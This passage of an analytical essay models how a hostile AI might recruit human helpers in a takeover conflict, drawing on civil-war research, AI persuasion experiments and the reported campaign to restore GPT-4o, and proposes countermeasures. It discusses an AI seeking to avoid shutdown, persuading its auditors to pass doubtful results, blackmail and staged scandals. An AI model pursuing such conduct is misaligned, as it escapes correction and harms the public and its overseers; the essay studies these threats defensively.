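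Some accounts describe stronger action. abramdemski's Shortform includes a secondhand account of how devoted users got OpenAI to restore its model GPT-4o after shutting it down. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a forum post written with AI assistance, mentions a "Keep4o" movement and death threats against OpenAI employees. Neither is good evidence of what the users did or what the model contributed. Customers also campaign for ordinary discontinued products, so users may have campaigned for GPT-4o without its encouragement. If the accounts are broadly right, though, people organised to keep a particular AI running, which an AI that feared being switched off would want.

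Someone who loves one chatbot's character has no obvious reason to help a different AI system, and may turn against it if it threatens the one he loves. Belief in a principle can motivate someone to help many different systems. A commenter quoted in *Persona Parasitology* opposes research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims people intend) and on corrigibility (making them accept correction), because he thinks companies would use it to make AI "more slavelike". He is one person, and he still wants AI to be friendly. Karnofsky says one of the objections he hears most often is that an AI victory might be fine because AIs have rights too. He answers that AIs may deserve rights and that he would welcome a compromise, but that AIs able to defeat us would not need to compromise and might care nothing for beauty or preventing suffering.

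Many people who sympathise with AI for moral reasons should find that answer persuasive, because their sympathy depends on the AI having interests that matter and perhaps on its caring about others. They might change sides if it began killing people. But the Afghan survey found that people forgive harm by their own side that they would not forgive from outsiders. Those who already regarded an AI as one of their own might excuse its violence.

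### A pound is not a life

An AI might also create conviction through argument. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's opinions further than ordinary participants, champion debaters or professional canvassers did. In the last experiment, people talked either to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. On average, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more.

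The AI's advantage on policy questions seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater's messages, it did no better than debaters they had coached. People were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought it had made things up.

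Participants in this experiment faced a very different decision from a recruit's. The money was a bonus they had only just received, and the cause was one few people object to. Losing a pound is hardly a risk. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI, so none of them knowingly took an AI's side.

The effect also wore off. About four and a half months later, the people in the charity experiment received a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected how much they gave. The AI's effect on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A person who joins a war has to keep choosing to fight, or at least not leave, through months of hunger and fear. Further conversations might renew the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test that.

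Persuasion could matter more when joining is no more dangerous than staying out. A speech worth 20 sacks of rice to the young farmer would not have changed his mind before the army's reprisals, but it would have once the risks were equal. The same reasoning applies to help that carries little risk. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI might influence the judgement of its auditors. An auditor who lets a doubtful result pass risks a reprimand at most, and might not realise that he had helped the AI.

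An AI could also gain by persuading people to do nothing. Rebels and governments alike want most civilians to stay quiet, and an AI could talk people out of resisting without asking them to risk anything. Among participants who at first opposed the policy they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of humans.

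### Outrage, pride and the fear of extinction

Fear of an AI that could kill everyone gives a purely self-interested person little reason to fight it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the AI would kill everyone if it won, that one more fighter lowers its chance of winning by one in ten million, and that fighting adds five percentage points to his own risk of death. Joining then adds 500,000 times as much to his risk of death as it removes. He does better to leave the fighting to others, even though he will die with everyone else if they fail.

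The result changes if he cares even slightly about strangers. If he values each of their lives at one ten-thousandth of his own, joining is worth 0.08 of a life to him, more than the 0.05 he expects to lose by it. Much weaker concern for others is enough here than in a war over one small nation, because so many lives are at stake. But he has to believe that they are, and the calculation would be different for someone who thinks the AI merely wants to run the economy.

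People in civil wars have rarely reasoned like this, and resistance to an AI would probably come more from outrage and pride. The defiance Wood found in El Salvador did not depend on expecting to win, so an AI could not count on ending resistance by proving it hopeless. Demonstrations of strength would deter people who back the likely winner, but not someone who would feel less than human if he gave in. People who had run their own affairs for generations might also find rule by a machine humiliating. Wood's evidence on this is indirect, because she found pride in new-found agency among people who had long been subordinate.

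Conviction doesn't guarantee many supporters or success. Most people in the areas Wood studied did not support the insurgents. In Peru, the Spanish ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake the capital, and he retreated as his followers' morale and loyalty dwindled.

Outrage also depends on whom people blame, and those who lost their savings to an AI's fraud, or their jobs in a scandal it staged, might be angry with a bank or a rival party instead of the AI. If an AI ruled through human allies, some people would see an ordinary political faction and judge it by whether its members were from their own community. Judging by the Afghan survey, an AI that people recognised as an outsider would probably lose more support for the harm it did than one that acted through their neighbours.

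### A side without villagers

The most important difference from a civil war is that an AI has no community of its own. Neighbours may hide a guerrilla because they owe his family a favour or are afraid of what people will say if they refuse. Most militia members in Sierra Leone had joined through someone they knew. An AI can do favours, but it has no relatives to ask for help and no standing in a village to lose. It also doesn't share its helpers' danger. If the devotion among the Libyan battalions came from facing death together, an AI with copies of itself on other servers could not easily inspire it, although its human helpers might form such bonds with each other if they met.

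Many of an AI's devoted helpers might never meet, and would have to take its word for how many others there were. In Wood's model, people act partly because they expect others to, so it would be hard to turn these helpers into a movement unless they found one another publicly, as the people campaigning for GPT-4o reportedly did.

An AI might have one advantage over rebels. Colombian recruits tended to join whichever armed group already operated where they lived, and chatbots are present almost everywhere. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week. But the Colombian groups had guns and controlled the roads, so people had reasons to fear them and opportunities to train with them. A chatbot offers only conversation, which makes its presence more like that of a radio station.

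Another difference is that rebels usually lose if they can't attract thousands of people, while the AIs in Karnofsky's essay might need only a few dozen in the right positions. Evidence about why most recruits join is therefore less useful than evidence about unusual people, and surveys of former fighters include very few of them. The closest comparison may be with informers, since an armed group also needs very few of those.

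### Weakening each pull

If relative risk draws people to a side, the obvious countermeasure is to keep neutrality safe. A government fighting an AI would have to protect people the AI threatened, and punish people only for what they had knowingly done, not for having used the system, lived near its servers or argued for its rights. Blackmail is much less effective if victims can report it without being ruined or prosecuted, and people who have helped the AI more than they intended are more likely to stop if they can do so safely. Colombia's programme for deserters attracted guerrillas who had joined for very different reasons.

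The Liberian experiment suggests that one way to counter recruitment by pay is to give people something they would lose by taking part, such as a payment still to come. Steady jobs for people with access to laboratories, data centres or weapons would work the same way. Rewards for reporting suspicious offers would exploit the weak loyalty of people who had accepted such offers.

Offering money is the wrong way to counter conviction, and experiments with Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees suggest that a symbolic concession works better. People who believe that AI systems can suffer might respond better to a serious inquiry into whether they can than to ridicule or compensation. Feeling unjustly treated also made young Muslims in Spain more willing to fight for their values, which is a reason not to treat everyone who is attached to a chatbot as a traitor. If an AI instead exploited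 an older grievance, as Cortés did, governments would have to address that grievance, which would be worth doing before any AI was involved.

The pride that would motivate people to resist an AI is easier to waste than to create. People who had helped decide how their communities used AI would have something of their own to defend, while those who had watched officials and companies decide everything for them might see an AI's victory as merely a change in who ruled them.

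Neutral people would be hardest to keep safe where they already relied on the AI. If a hospital used the hostile system to choose treatments and the government cut off access to it, patients would die, and their families might blame the government. The hospital would need another way to choose treatments before the conflict began.
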